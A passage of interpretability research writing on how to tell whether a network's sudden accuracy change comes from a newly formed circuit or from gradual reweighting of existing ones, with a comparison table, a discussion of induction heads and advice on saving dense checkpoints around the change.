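The most informative checkpoints come just before accuracy changes, because this is where the two readings make different predictions.

| Measurement | If a new circuit forms suddenly | If existing circuits change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margins on individual questions | Flat, then a jump within a few steps | Steady movement long before accuracy changes |
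| Removing the older mechanism before accuracy changes | No correct rule appears | Correct answers appear |
| Running the newer circuit alone at that point | It fails | It already works |
| Contribution of the older mechanism during the change | May fall sharply or stay the same | The balance with the newer one shifts slowly |

Researchers need to keep individual questions and training runs separate, since averaging over either can smooth out a jump. They also need to measure each mechanism's contribution, as restricted and excluded loss do for modular addition. The last row is the least decisive, because the older mechanism may survive whether the change is sudden or gradual.

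Induction heads don't fit completely in either column. Their parts begin to connect before the circuit works, and each part is of little use until the others are ready. A researcher could test for a half-built circuit by inserting the finished version of one part into an earlier checkpoint and seeing whether the rest already works. Singh and colleagues' clamping is similar, but they apply it from the start of training.

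To get denser checkpoints around a change without repeating the whole run, a researcher can restart from the last checkpoint before the change and save every few steps until it is over. If the new run uses the same data in the same order, it should follow the original closely. The researcher can also restart from that checkpoint with different data to test whether the speed and timing of the change depend on the particular examples.
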